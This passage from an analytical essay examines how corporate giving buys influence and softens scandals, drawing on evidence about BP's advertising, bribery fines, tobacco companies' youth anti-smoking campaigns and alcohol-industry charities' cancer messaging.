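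Companies can also gain influence by repeatedly choosing which groups to fund. The St. Louis branch of the NAACP lost its regular grant from Peabody Coal after criticising coal to the Environmental Protection Agency. When the branch president asked about the money, the company replied, "We only give money to our friends". Philip Morris's funding for the Young Women's Christian Association ended after the association signed a public letter criticising tobacco marketing. Neither company had to ask for a change of opinion, and other recipients could infer that criticism might end their funding.

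If non-profits had to disclose their grants when they comment, an agency could discount the ten opponents' comments accordingly. When AT&T sought approval to merge with T-Mobile, a homeless shelter and a special-needs employment agency were among the grant recipients that wrote in support without mentioning the company's money. Disclosure would be less useful when grants lead charities to stay silent, because a charity that drops a campaign files no comment.

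## A good reputation as insurance against scandal

The benefits *B* in the gift inequality include gentler treatment after a scandal. *Reputational insurance* is goodwill that a firm builds beforehand, which softens the penalty when the firm is caught doing harm.

### Bad acts and bad minds

Godfrey (2005), in *The Relationship between Corporate Philanthropy and Shareholder Wealth*, based the theory on criminal law. In the common-law tradition a crime usually requires both a bad act and a bad mind, or *mens rea*. A driver whose brakes fail may do as much damage as one who aims at a pedestrian, but courts treat them very differently. Godfrey argues that people judge companies in a similar way:

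1. A firm gives to a cause that a community values, and the community believes the gift is sincere. The firm now has what Godfrey calls moral capital.
2. The firm later harms somebody. Outsiders can see the harm, but not what the managers knew or intended.
3. Outsiders fill the gap with what they know of the firm's character. The gifts count as character evidence, so people are readier to believe in an accident than in recklessness.
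4. They punish the firm less. Customers and staff stay, regulators demand less, and the shareholders lose less money.

The third step requires some doubt about what happened. Godfrey expects gifts to help most when the other evidence about a firm is unclear, and least when it contradicts the impression they give. He thinks no record of giving could have saved the energy company Enron, whose misconduct was plain. The case of Unocal was less clear. Activists accused the oil company of complicity in repression around its gas pipeline in Burma. Unocal pointed to its spending on schools and health care nearby, implying that such a company wouldn't knowingly support brutality.

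American sentencing guidelines also give a convicted company a "culpability score". Godfrey lists some of the questions used to set it, such as whether the company had a serious compliance programme, reported itself or had offended before. None of them is about charity, so a gift would have to help by improving how prosecutors, judges and jurors see the company.

Godfrey also calculated how much a firm should give. If *L* is the value of the relationships it could lose and α is the chance of a bad act, complete protection is worth αL. With $2 billion at stake and a 2% chance each year, that is $40 million a year. Protection that saved only a quarter of the loss would be worth $10 million. The value of protection rises with α, so a firm that expects to do harm has reason to give more. Generous giving may therefore mean that managers are worried, although the public is supposed to see it as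 a sign of good character.

### Share prices after bad news

Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009), in *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value*, tested the theory on 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003. They used an *event study*, which compares how a share price moves around a piece of news with how it would otherwise be expected to move. Suppose the market is flat, and when a regulator sues, the shares of companies with few good works fall by 3% while those of companies with many fall by 2%. The good works would then appear to have saved 1% of the company's value.

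Good works aimed at society at large, or at groups outside the firm's ordinary business, protected share prices, but those aimed at trading partners didn't. If customers count as trading partners, the invented scooter company's grant to the hospital charity would protect its share price more than fitting better brakes would, though better brakes would lead to fewer scandals.

*Does Engagement in Corporate Social Responsibility Provide Strategic Insurance-Like Effects?* (Shiu and Yang, 2016) analysed 1,384 negative events found by searching the *Wall Street Journal* for words such as "fraud" and "pollution". It measured prices from three days before each event to three days after. Companies with a long record of good works lost less on their shares and bonds, but the protection disappeared after a second event. Shiu and Yang suggest that there may be a "credibility cliff", where people who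 excused the first event as bad luck start to doubt that the good works were ever sincere. Flammer (2013) found similar protection against environmental news, and also that investors had come to punish environmental harm more severely over time.

These results fit Godfrey's theory, but another possible explanation is that companies with many good works are better run, in which case investors are right to expect a smaller fine or a quicker recovery. *The BP Oil Spill* (Heflin and Wallace, 2017) found that after BP's 2010 spill, oil and gas firms drilling in American waters lost less share value if they had disclosed more about their environmental performance. Those firms had not caused the spill, so investors had nothing to forgive. They may have thought the firms were better prepared for stricter rules.

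### Fines for foreign bribery

Prosecutors' treatment of companies is a cleaner test because prosecutors don't buy the company's products or own its shares. Hong, Kubik and colleagues (2019), in *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility*, studied 131 cases from 1989 to 2016 under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials. Nearly all such cases end in a settlement. The guidelines tie the penalty to the revenue from the bribes but leave plenty of room to bargain. The average penalty was $22 million.

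Companies with a good reputation might get a better deal because prosecutors give them the benefit of the doubt. Both sides also know that a jury might do so, which makes a trial less attractive to the prosecutors. (Hong and colleagues cite earlier research in which companies facing a jury trial aimed advertising and good works at the area where the jurors were likely to live.)

Hong and colleagues measured reputation with a commercial rating of about 60 strengths and concerns, comparing each company with others in its industry. Higher-rated companies paid smaller penalties for similar bribes. But their bribes might have been less serious in ways that the case files don't record, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only the part of the rating predicted by the length of the legal code in the company's home state. States with longer codes tend to have higher-rated companies, and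 a state's code shouldn't affect how badly a foreign subsidiary behaves.

The published headline is that one extra point on the standardised rating cuts the penalty by 65%, or $14.3 million. That misreads the estimate. The outcome is a logarithm, so a coefficient of −0.65 means a cut of 1 − e^−0.65, which is 48%, or about $10.5 million on the average penalty. Converting the other main estimates in the same way gives these reductions:

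| How the study allowed for the size of the bribery | Simple comparison | Using state legal codes |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty divided by bribe revenue | 22% | 48% |
| Penalty, with bribe revenue as a control | 26% | 36% |

These discounts are still large, but an earlier draft, *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong and Liskovich, 2015), put the saving at only $2 million, so their size is uncertain. The legal-code method is also imperfect because states with longer codes pay their judges more and have higher earnings, and their companies may have better compliance departments, which prosecutors are supposed to reward. Hong and colleagues found that higher-rated companies were no more likely to report their own violations, which eases the concern about compliance somewhat.

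Charity is also only a small part of the rating. A company can earn a point by giving away more than 1.5% of its pre-tax profits, but it can earn others by funding its pension plan properly or avoiding pollution violations. The study is decent evidence that a good general reputation lowers fines, but it can't show how much of that reputation a company could buy with grants alone.

### BP's green advertising

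From 2000 to 2008, the oil company BP ran a campaign called "Beyond Petroleum", with a new sun-shaped logo and advertisements about its efforts to reduce environmental damage. By 2008, a third of people in one survey thought BP was a "green" brand. In April 2010, its Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing about 206 million gallons of oil.

*Advertising and Environmental Stewardship* (Barrage, Chyn and Hastings, 2020) compared BP fuel stations with stations in areas that had no BP outlet. In May 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon spill, BP's prices fell by 2.9 cents a gallon relative to the others, up to 18% of a typical retail margin. Over the five months until BP sealed the well, its prices fell by an average of 1.1 cents, and its sales to drivers with company fuel cards fell by 4.2%.

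The researchers then tested whether the fall was smaller where BP had advertised more. BP may have advertised most where people already liked it, so a simple comparison could mislead. They therefore counted the elections for mayor, governor and senator in each area during the years of BP's campaign. Election advertising crowds out other advertising, and the law sets election dates, so areas with more elections saw less of BP's campaign for reasons unrelated to their opinion of BP.

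By this method, an extra $3.6 million of advertising reduced the price fall by 1.44 cents, enough to cancel the average fall. The protection seemed stronger in areas with more hybrid cars and members of environmental groups. There it came from BP's corporate advertising, not local promotions for its stations, which suggests the green message mattered. BP's share of fuel stations also fell by about 6% in areas with little advertising, with no detectable fall elsewhere. But Barrage and colleagues found no effect of advertising on fuel-card sales. And $3.6 million is more than twice what BP spent in the average area, so the price result may depend heavily on a few areas with a lot of advertising.

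The protection was probably not worth its price. To recover $3.6 million at 1.44 cents a gallon, BP's stations in an area would have to sell 250 million gallons during the five months, which would take 500 stations each selling 100,000 gallons a month. But BP presumably ran the campaign to sell fuel in ordinary years, and got the protection as an extra.

The result is more worrying because the campaign was advertising rather than a safety contribution, so the protection didn't depend on BP running its rigs safely. An official commission traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by BP and its contractors, many of which saved them time and money. Chyn said in the American Economic Association's *Beyond reproach* (2020) that advertising "convinces consumers that negative events are accidental or bad luck".

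McGuire and colleagues later compared BP with a composite of similar oil companies. According to Scimex's *Largest marine oil spill in history didn't harm BP's long-term stock market* (2022), BP's reputation fell by half relative to the composite and stayed damaged until 2017, but its share returns were not significantly worse from one year after the accident. Most of the insurance studies use share prices over a few days, so they may measure a loss that investors would have recovered anyway.

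### When goodwill backfires

Godfrey's theory also predicts that giving will sometimes fail, because a gift earns goodwill only if people approve of the cause and believe the motive is sincere. In 1996 the psychologist Gordon reviewed laboratory studies of ingratiation and found that people who seem to be currying favour become less liked. A company that people already distrust could therefore lose standing by giving.

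The telephone company AT&T offended both sides of the abortion debate. It had long funded Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions among other services, and stopped in 1990 under pressure from anti-abortion groups. Supporters of abortion rights could conclude that the company had never believed in the cause. Opponents had little reason to believe AT&T had changed its mind, because they had seen it give way only to pressure.

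A reputation for virtue could also make a scandal worse by making the company look hypocritical. In Acuti and colleagues' experiment, companies that appeared hypocritical lost legitimacy. Shiu and Yang describe another experiment in which companies with a short history of good works were less able than long-standing givers to use those works to counter bad publicity, partly because consumers were more sceptical.

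But there is less evidence that a good reputation makes a scandal more damaging than that it limits the damage. Shiu and Yang found that the protection disappeared after a second event, which doesn't show that virtuous companies then did worse than others. The BP study is a fair test, because drivers who had believed the advertisements had the most reason to feel cheated. Prices fell less where BP had advertised more, whereas they would have fallen further there if anger at hypocrisy had dominated. Drivers aren't the whole public, though, and environmental groups did protest about BP's hypocrisy.

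Godfrey advises managers to avoid looking ingratiating by publishing their grants, keeping the amounts steady and perhaps letting a foundation make the decisions. This advice works equally well for sincere and insincere donors. Using a foundation is also weak evidence that grants are independent of the company's interests, because corporate foundations tend to give more in a congressional district when its representative joins a committee that matters to the company.

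### A rare, severe accident

Household insurance is most useful in a disaster, but goodwill seems to be least useful then. It depends on doubt about whether the company is to blame, and a disaster brings investigators who remove that doubt. Most of the evidence also comes from moderate trouble, such as bribery cases with an average penalty of $22 million.

The Deepwater Horizon spill is the exception, but the researchers measured protection for only a small part of the loss. If 10,000 BP stations each sold 100,000 gallons a month, a price fall of 1.1 cents a gallon would cost them $55 million over five months. Independent dealers run most fuel stations, so BP didn't bear all of that loss. BP paid $4 billion to settle the American government's criminal case alone, and nobody knows whether the advertising reduced that settlement.

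Unlike a homeowner with insurance, a firm with goodwill has no contract stating what it will receive after an accident. The public decides afterward what the goodwill is worth. Godfrey explains that no ordinary insurer would sell this cover because each firm's relationships are different, the losses are hard to measure, and many come from deliberate decisions. An insurer won't pay a homeowner who commits arson, but better-regarded companies got lower fines for bribery, which is also deliberate.

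Household insurance uses everyone's premiums to compensate the victim of a fire. But when goodwill reduces a firm's fine, the firm keeps money that would otherwise have gone to the public, and the people it harmed get nothing extra.

If a firm expects at most one terrible accident, it may not matter much that goodwill protects it only once. The firm has to build the goodwill years in advance, and BP's case suggests that it can last at least two years after the spending stops. But prevention will often be a better investment. If a firm has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost it $10 billion, goodwill that reduced the cost by 5% would be worth $5 million a year, while halving the chance of the accident would be worth $50 million a year.

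Goodwill, like low fines, gives the firm less reason to prevent accidents. If it reduced the cost of an accident by 30%, halving the chance of one would be worth only $35 million a year. An insurer can deal with this problem by inspecting the building or charging careless owners more. Nobody does that for a company's reputation, unless regulators inspect the company themselves or set fines regardless of how well people think of it.

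## Tobacco companies' campaigns against youth smoking

From the early 1980s, American tobacco companies paid for booklets, school lessons, shop signs and television adverts meant to stop children from smoking. Researchers have surveys of many thousands of teenagers and the companies' internal files on these programmes, so they can compare what the companies wanted with what they told children and what the children then did.

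A tobacco company would lose future customers if its campaign kept teenagers from smoking because, according to the U.S. Surgeon General's *Preventing Tobacco Use Among Youth and Young Adults* (2012), most smokers start in adolescence or earlier. The invented scooter company, by contrast, loses nothing if its helmets work. In the gift inequality, the tobacco company's lost sales add to the cost *g*, so the most profitable campaign would impress lawmakers without changing how many teenagers smoke.

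### How the companies measured success

Anne Landman, Pamela Ling and Stanton Glantz analysed nearly 500 internal documents about the youth programmes. They found a 1991 Philip Morris paper on how the company would judge its "youth initiatives", according to *Tobacco industry youth anti-smoking programs designed to promote the industry, study shows* (2002), a summary from UCSF, Ling and Glantz's university. Philip Morris would count the programmes as successful if legislators introduced and passed fewer restrictions on sales and marketing, and passed more laws that suited the industry. In the mid-1980s the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying organisation, asked its lobbyists to rate the youth programmes as legislative tools. Landman and colleagues found detailed assessments of publicity and legislation, but no study of whether fewer children smoked.

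In a confidential presentation from about 1982, the Tobacco Institute suggested that a programme to discourage adolescents from smoking "might prevent or delay further regulation of the tobacco industry". The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an American group that opposes the industry, quotes another Tobacco Institute paper, from 1991, which proposed using the youth programme to reinforce the belief that peer pressure, not advertising, causes youth smoking. In a 1995 draft speech, the head of Philip Morris, Joseph Morgan, warned of severe marketing restrictions unless the company quickly did something to "project that sense of industry responsibility".

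The campaign group chose quotations that supported its case, but the 1991 success criteria are harder to dismiss, because a company that also cared about the children would presumably have measured how many of them smoked. Gladys Kessler, the federal judge who ruled in 2006 that the companies had violated racketeering law, also concluded from the documents that they had designed the programmes for public relations.

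The companies did later pay for an evaluation. In 1998 Philip Morris and its competitor Brown & Williamson began promoting LifeSkills Training, a school course that had reduced smoking in government-funded research and that covered the health effects of tobacco. Their evaluator reported in 2000 that students who took the course knew more about those effects. Smoking had increased both among these students and in a control group. Because smoking normally rises as children get older, the evaluator needed to compare the two increases, but didn't, saying that the groups were too different. Philip Morris continued anyway, and gave schools more than $37 million for the course between 1999 and 2007.

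Philip Morris seems to have had a political use for even the best of these programmes, LifeSkills Training. The U.S. Surgeon General describes evidence that the companies wanted states to spend money from a legal settlement with the industry on the course. States that did so would have less left for campaigns attacking the companies.

### What the programmes told children and shopkeepers

The Tobacco Institute published its booklet *Helping Youth Decide* in 1984 with the National Association of State Boards of Education. The booklet taught families to communicate and make responsible decisions but gave no specific advice on avoiding tobacco. The association withdrew in 1988 after disagreements about content. The Tobacco Institute then set up its own non-profit organisation, which it presented as a group of educators and youth workers.

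Most of the industry's programmes covered peer pressure and the law against selling cigarettes to minors, but generally left out addiction, serious disease and tobacco advertising, and didn't advise parents to quit. They also described smoking as an "adult choice", which may make it more appealing to teenagers who want to seem grown-up. Two critics, DiFranza and McAfee, warned in 1992 that this made cigarettes a "forbidden fruit". When DeBon and Klesges showed seventh-grade students in Memphis the approaches of a Tobacco Institute brochure and one from the American Lung Association, a health charity, the students rated the charity's approach more effective on six of seven topics. They rated the Tobacco Institute's approach higher only on the point that smoking was illegal for them.

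According to HealthDay's *Big Tobacco's Anti-Smoking Ads Boost Teen Smoking*, Carolyn Levy, who directed Philip Morris's youth programmes, testified that their aim was to delay smoking until age 18. Public health campaigns try to persuade people never to start. A campaign that achieved Levy's aim would do a great deal of good, even though the aim sounds cynical, because many people who reached 18 without smoking would presumably never take it up, so the adverts' results matter more than the wording of the goal.

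The programmes for shopkeepers are easier to test, because researchers can send teenagers in to buy cigarettes. In 1991 DiFranza and Brown checked 156 shops in Massachusetts, a year after the Tobacco Institute launched a campaign called "It's the Law". Only seven shops were taking part, and six of those were willing to sell to minors, as were 131 of the other 149. In California, shops with signs from a later campaign, "We Card", sold to minors about as often as shops with no sign, and more often than shops with government signs.

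"We Card" was more useful in politics. In a 1996 industry survey, retailers called blocking stronger policies an excellent use of the programme. The following year, the Tobacco Institute credited "We Card" with helping to pass "reasonable" state laws, which stopped towns from making stricter rules. A weak state law that overrides local ones helps the industry more than defeating any single local proposal.

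### "Think. Don't Smoke" and "truth"

In December 1998 Philip Morris launched a $100 million television campaign aimed at children aged 10 to 14, according to California Healthline's *Philip Morris*. The adverts carried the slogan "Think. Don't Smoke" and showed confident teenagers explaining why they had chosen not to smoke. In February 2000 the American Legacy Foundation, a non-profit, launched a rival campaign called "truth". Its adverts showed rebellious teenagers attacking tobacco companies for their marketing and for hiding the dangers of smoking.

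Farrelly, Healton and colleagues (2002), in *Getting to the truth*, compared the "truth" campaign with Philip Morris's adverts using two national telephone surveys of 12- to 17-year-olds. The first covered 3,439 teenagers just before "truth" began, and the second covered 6,233 others in autumn 2000. Between the surveys, agreement with several beliefs that "truth" promoted rose by 6.6% to 26.4%, according to The Communication Initiative's *Getting to the Truth*. Teenagers who had seen "truth" were more likely to hold anti-tobacco attitudes and slightly less likely to intend to smoke. Those who had seen the Philip Morris adverts generally held no stronger anti-tobacco attitudes, were less likely to believe that cigarette companies lie about health, and were more open to smoking.

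Three-quarters of the teenagers could describe a "truth" advert and two-thirds a Philip Morris one, so lack of reach doesn't explain the difference. *Getting to the Truth* (Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich, 2002), the foundation's own report on the surveys, found that "truth" appealed about equally to smokers and non-smokers. The Philip Morris adverts appealed least to teenagers who smoked or were open to smoking.

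However, "Think. Don't Smoke" had already been running for a year when the first survey took place, so the researchers had no measurement from before the campaign. They could only compare teenagers who remembered the adverts with those who didn't, and teenagers who are thinking of smoking may pay more attention to a cigarette company's adverts.

Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, did better by following the same students from 2000 to 2002. They analysed 16,327 students from seven communities and tested whether those who neither smoked nor intended to at the start had changed by the end. The table gives odds ratios comparing students who often remembered seeing a campaign with students who rarely or never did. A ratio of 1 means the odds of an outcome were the same in both groups, and a ratio of 2 means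 they were twice as high among students who often remembered seeing the campaign.

| Outcome by 2002 | Often saw "truth" | Often saw "Think. Don't Smoke" |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to smoke soon | 0.48 | 1.76 |
| Expects to be smoking in five years | 0.62 | No significant link |
| Smoked in the past 30 days | 0.75 | No significant link |
| Smoked on at least 20 of the past 30 days | 0.73 | No significant link |

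If 10% of the students who rarely saw the Philip Morris adverts came to intend to smoke soon, an odds ratio of 1.76 would make that about 16% among those who often saw them. But Davis and colleagues tested five measures of intention, and only this one had a significant link to "Think. Don't Smoke", so the result may be due to chance, although the 2002 surveys pointed in the same direction. The campaign also did some good among students at low risk of smoking, who became more likely to disapprove of smoking. The results suggest that "Think. Don't Smoke" failed to prevent smoking, but they are weak evidence that it caused any.

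The good results for "truth" are also open to some doubt. The study began as an experiment in which randomly chosen communities received extra "truth" advertising. Awareness rose only modestly there, and smoking didn't differ significantly between the communities, so Davis and colleagues relied instead on what individual students remembered. Staff of the American Legacy Foundation also co-wrote both the 2002 surveys and this study, so the sponsor of "truth" helped evaluate its rival.

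The adverts may still have bought Philip Morris some legitimacy. *Sustaining 'truth'* (Farrelly, Davis and colleagues, 2009) pooled eight surveys of 35,074 teenagers and found that those exposed to the Philip Morris adverts had more favourable attitudes to the tobacco industry. In this industry, such a gain may itself be harmful. The U.S. Surgeon General cites a substantial body of research showing that young people who distrust tobacco companies are less likely to start smoking. If so, adverts that improve teenagers' opinion of Philip Morris weaken one of their protections against smoking.

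### Adverts aimed at parents

Philip Morris also ran adverts from 1999 to 2006 encouraging parents to talk to their children about smoking. Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues studied both kinds of company advert in *Effect of televised, tobacco company-funded smoking prevention advertising on youth smoking-related beliefs* (2006). They used television ratings from 75 areas, rather than anyone's memory, to estimate how many adverts the average teenager in each area saw, and combined the estimates with school surveys of 103,172 students from 1999 to 2002. Public agencies and a health charity paid for the work, which also removes the conflict of interest.

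Tobacco companies' anti-smoking adverts aimed at teenagers had little relation to whether they smoked. But among students in grades 10 and 12, mostly aged 15 to 18, each additional parent-targeted advert was associated with 12% higher odds of having smoked in the past 30 days. If 25% of students smoked, that would correspond to a rise to about 27%. Students who saw more of the parent-targeted adverts also thought smoking less harmful, approved of it more and were more likely to intend to smoke. Perhaps older teenagers resent being discussed as children whom their parents must manage.

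Cheryl Olson, a public health researcher who advised Philip Morris, defended the company in *An Insider's View of Philip Morris' Anti-Smoking Campaign*, a 2006 blog post. She pointed out that the average student saw only 1.13 parent adverts in four months, or about 34 seconds out of some 366 hours of television. She doubted so little advertising could change anyone's behaviour. She also thought the researchers should have used a 99% confidence level instead of 95%, because very large samples make trivial differences look significant.

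The statistical complaint doesn't overturn the finding, because the published 95% range for the odds ratio of recent smoking, 1.04 to 1.19, implies a 99% range of about 1.02 to 1.22, which is still above 1. Olson's point about 34 seconds is stronger, because an effect that large from so little exposure is hard to believe. The adverts may have run more often where older teenagers were already smoking more. Wakefield and colleagues adjusted for cigarette prices, smoke-free laws and other anti-smoking advertising, but they couldn't adjust for everything. I think their study is good evidence that the parent adverts did no good, but only suggestive evidence that they did harm.

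Olson also wrote that she and other academics reviewed the company's material for honesty and unintended harm. She was proud of the brochures, 70 million of which had gone to parents, and said Philip Morris was spending hundreds of millions of dollars, beyond what its legal settlement required. There is no reason to doubt her sincerity, but she didn't work on the television adverts or set the budget. Judge Kessler noted that in 2003 Philip Morris budgeted $110 million for youth smoking prevention and spent more than $7.1 billion on sales incentives and promotions. Sincere advisers can improve a brochure, but they also make the company look more trustworthy, whatever its executives intend.

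The company could use that trust in court. Wakefield and other researchers analysed transcripts from 29 tobacco lawsuits between 1992 and 2002, in which industry witnesses said youth smoking greatly concerned them. A jury deciding whether a company had deliberately marketed cigarettes to children would hear that the company had spent millions telling them not to smoke.

### Industry money without industry control

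Tobacco companies also paid for the "truth" campaign, though not by choice. In November 1998 they settled lawsuits brought by 46 states, agreeing to pay $206 billion over 25 years. The settlement created the American Legacy Foundation, now called Truth Initiative, to reduce smoking. State governors, legislators, attorneys general and health experts sat on its board. The companies supplied the money but did not decide how it was spent, as with the levy that Britain later imposed on gambling companies.

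Control over the money probably explains much of the difference between the campaigns. The foundation's best-received advert said that the industry's product kills 1,200 people a day, which no company would pay to say about itself. Philip Morris might have hired better advertising agencies or more advisers like Olson, but it would never have funded adverts accusing itself of lying, and those accusations seem to have made the foundation's campaign work.

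Under the settlement, the companies kept one limit on the foundation, which could not use the money for a "personal attack" on, or "vilification" of, any person or company. Lorillard, the maker of Newport cigarettes, accused the foundation's "truth" campaign of breaking this rule. One of the campaign's radio adverts featured a caller offering to sell Lorillard dog urine as a source of the urea found in cigarettes. The foundation spent years in court defending its most effective message before the Supreme Court of Delaware ruled in 2006 that the adverts were neither personal attacks nor vilification.

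Under the settlement, the largest payments funding the "truth" campaign would continue after 2003 only if the signing companies kept about 99% of the cigarette market, and their share fell below that. By 2009, according to Davis and colleagues, the campaign's funding had fallen by more than half from its 2001 peak.

The "truth" campaign appears to have reduced smoking while its funding lasted. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's catalogue of programme evaluations, describes a study in which teenagers with greater exposure to the campaign had lower odds of smoking (odds ratio 0.78). Smoking among school students fell by 3.2% a year before the campaign and 6.8% a year after it began, but cigarette prices also rose after the settlement, so the whole change can't be attributed to "truth". *Cost and Threshold Analysis of the FinishIt Campaign to Prevent Youth Smoking* cites an estimate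 that "truth" kept more than 450,000 young people from smoking over four years. A later study of young adults, *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking*, found no link between exposure and smoking one or two years after people saw the adverts, though its subjects were older than the teenagers "truth" was made for.

### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World and JUUL

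Tobacco companies have since funded a body that looks more independent. In 2017 Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States, pledged about $80 million a year for 12 years to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Its president was Derek Yach, who had led work on tobacco at the World Health Organization (WHO). The foundation's rules gave the company no say over its research, but the WHO urged governments and health bodies not to work with it. The company was selling heated tobacco as a replacement for cigarettes, and the foundation promoted research on helping smokers switch to such products, so the company had little need to influence individual studies.

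The company could also change the amount it gave, and it cut its pledge in 2020. In 2023 the two sides ended their agreement with a final payment of $122.5 million. The foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking in 2024 and says that it no longer accepts tobacco industry money. It is therefore more independent than it was, although it began work under the new name with money from the company's final payment.

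In 2018 the e-cigarette maker JUUL Labs returned to the older approach, offering schools a prevention course and $10,000 to districts that used it. According to the US CDC's *Tobacco Industry Sponsored Youth Prevention Programs in Schools*, an independent review found that the course wasn't based on evidence, didn't mention JUUL's own product and ignored the industry's role in promoting tobacco to young people. It also taught mindfulness, which nobody had shown to prevent smoking. The booklets of the 1980s had much the same omissions, but this time health groups recognised them, and JUUL dropped the course after the bad publicity. In 2023 it agreed to pay $462 million to settle claims by six states and the District of Columbia that it had marketed to minors. In July 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised JUUL to keep selling its e-cigarettes in tobacco and menthol flavours.

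## Alcohol-funded charities and what they tell the public

Bad publicity made JUUL drop its school course, but alcohol companies meet less resistance when they pay for similar work. They fund *social aspects organisations*, which promote responsible drinking and comment on alcohol policy. By 2013, more than 40 of them were operating in at least 27 countries (McCambridge, Kypri and colleagues, 2013, *Be aware of Drinkaware*). Two British ones are among the best documented, partly because researchers have obtained some of their emails with a public health agency.

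### The Portman Group and Drinkaware

Britain's largest drinks producers set up the Portman Group in 1989 and still fund it. It argues their case to ministers and runs the industry's voluntary rules on how companies label, package and promote alcohol. McCambridge and colleagues report that the group tried to pay academics to write anonymous critiques of evidence reviews sponsored by the World Health Organization. In 2004 the British government made the group responsible for informing the public about alcohol, and it launched a website called Drinkaware.

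In 2006 the Portman Group signed a memorandum with the Department of Health, the Home Office and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Drinkaware became a separate charity. Alcohol producers, supermarkets and other alcohol retailers fund Drinkaware through voluntary donations. Its trustees in 2013 included doctors and people from the industry. A Medical Advisory Panel of outside doctors and scientists approves its health information.

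One funder complained to a 2013 review about organisations that used the Drinkaware brand "without actually having to put any cash up". The complaint suggests that funders thought the brand was worth something to them.

The Portman Group openly takes positions on policy, while Drinkaware's role is education. Drinkaware told MPs in 2012 that its rules barred it from lobbying or talking about policy. Despite these rules, it commented on *minimum unit pricing* (MUP), a legal floor price for each unit (10 ml) of pure alcohol, which the British government was then considering. It warned on its website that the policy would make happy hours "slightly less cheerful" and mentioned no evidence in its favour. In 2012 a trade association for wine and spirits described Drinkaware in a presentation as an "alternative to MUP". The presentation is good evidence of what one part of the industry hoped to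 get from the charity, though it doesn't show that Drinkaware's staff shared the aim.

In 2012, MPs on the Health Committee asked Drinkaware to address its "perceived lack of independence". The review that followed found no "undue industry influence", but a communications agency wrote it, and the five people overseeing it included a Heineken director who had earlier led the wine and spirits association's campaign against minimum pricing in Scotland.

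### Cancer information from 26 organisations

Alcohol causes about 4% of new cancer cases, and the risk of some cancers rises even at low levels of drinking. Drinkaware's own page on breast cancer cited studies in which the risk increased by 7% to 12% for every 10 grams of alcohol a day, a little more than one British unit. If 12 in 100 women who don't drink developed breast cancer, about 13 in 100 women who drink 10 grams a day would. A website can fairly tell moderate drinkers that this increase is small, but not that it doesn't exist.

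In *How alcohol industry organisations mislead the public about alcohol and cancer*, Petticrew, Maani Hessari and colleagues (2018, first published online in 2017) examined what industry bodies told the public about the cancer risk from drinking. Some accounts give the sample as 27 organisations and others as 26 because the researchers identified 27 in late 2016 but couldn't open one website. Of the 26 they analysed, 21 were social aspects organisations and five were producers.

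Two researchers extracted the text about cancer and sorted it into 15 codes, which they grouped into three strategies: denial or omission, distortion, and distraction. They judged that 24 of the 26 organisations left out or misrepresented significant evidence.

| Strategy | What the organisations did | How many did it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Denied a link with at least one type of cancer | 5 |
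| Omission | Left out cancer, or particular cancers | 18 of 26 |
| Distortion | Stated or implied that only heavy or binge drinking carries a risk of some common cancers | 12 of 20 social aspects organisations |
| Distraction | Presented alcohol as one of many risk factors | 8 social aspects organisations |

Éduc'alcool, in Quebec, wrote that nobody had shown moderate drinking to cause breast cancer. DrinkWise, in Australia, published an interactive diagram of the body with links for the heart, liver, skin and other organs but none for the breast. The Portman Group objected to new British drinking guidelines, arguing that alcohol has no link with "the vast majority of cancer types". Counting types understates the problem, because breast and bowel cancer, both of which alcohol causes, are among the most common. Twenty-one of the organisations gave no information or misleading information about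 breast cancer, and 22 did so about bowel cancer.

When two researchers coded the quotations independently, their agreement score (*kappa*) was 0.4, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone would make them agree on half the quotations, a kappa of 0.4 means they agreed on 70%. That is mediocre, so the exact counts for each strategy are uncertain. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether government websites in 2016 were any better. Petticrew wasn't neutral either, because he had co-chaired a committee that worked on the British drinking guidelines, which the Portman Group was disputing.

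### Drinkaware's reply

Four of the organisations replied in the same journal. Drinkaware's reply was the most detailed. In Larsen, Wallace and colleagues (2018), *Accuracy of alcohol and breast cancer risk information on Drinkaware's website*, members of its staff and medical panel made three main points:

- The study quoted one paragraph, about age, sex and family history, and accused Drinkaware of failing to acknowledge alcohol's independent risk. Earlier on the same page, Drinkaware had written that there was "good evidence to suggest that alcohol increases the risk of developing breast cancer".
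- The paragraph was accurate, and a page that left out the other risk factors would have been incomplete.
- The medical panel approved the information, and the industry had no influence over it.

The first point is right, and the study was unfair to that page. The second is reasonable, although accurate statements can still mislead through their order and emphasis. The third is weaker, because a panel that checks medical facts may not notice what a website leaves out, such as the evidence on price. Seven months after the reply appeared, the head of Public Health England, who was defending Drinkaware at the time, asked for the charity's medical advisers to discuss whether alcohol "causes" cancer or "contributes" to it. He believed the evidence supported "causes".

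The other three replies also made narrow points. The Portman Group said its document was a technical response to a government consultation, not advice for drinkers. Éduc'alcool said its text dated from 2005, before the World Health Organization's cancer agency added breast and bowel cancer to its list in 2007. The International Alliance for Responsible Drinking, which producers fund, agreed to amend a sentence that readers could misinterpret. Even if all four organisations had been entirely right, at least 20 of the other 22 would still have published misleading or incomplete information. The replies therefore weaken the criticism of Drinkaware much more than the finding about the industry.

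Bartlett and McCambridge (2021) analysed this exchange and two later ones in *Appropriating the Literature*. They argue that the replies mainly give the organisations something to cite when they want to call the research controversial. Drinkaware did cite its first reply in its second. But journals have good reason to print a reply that corrects a mistake, as Drinkaware's did. McCambridge had also already urged people not to support the charity.

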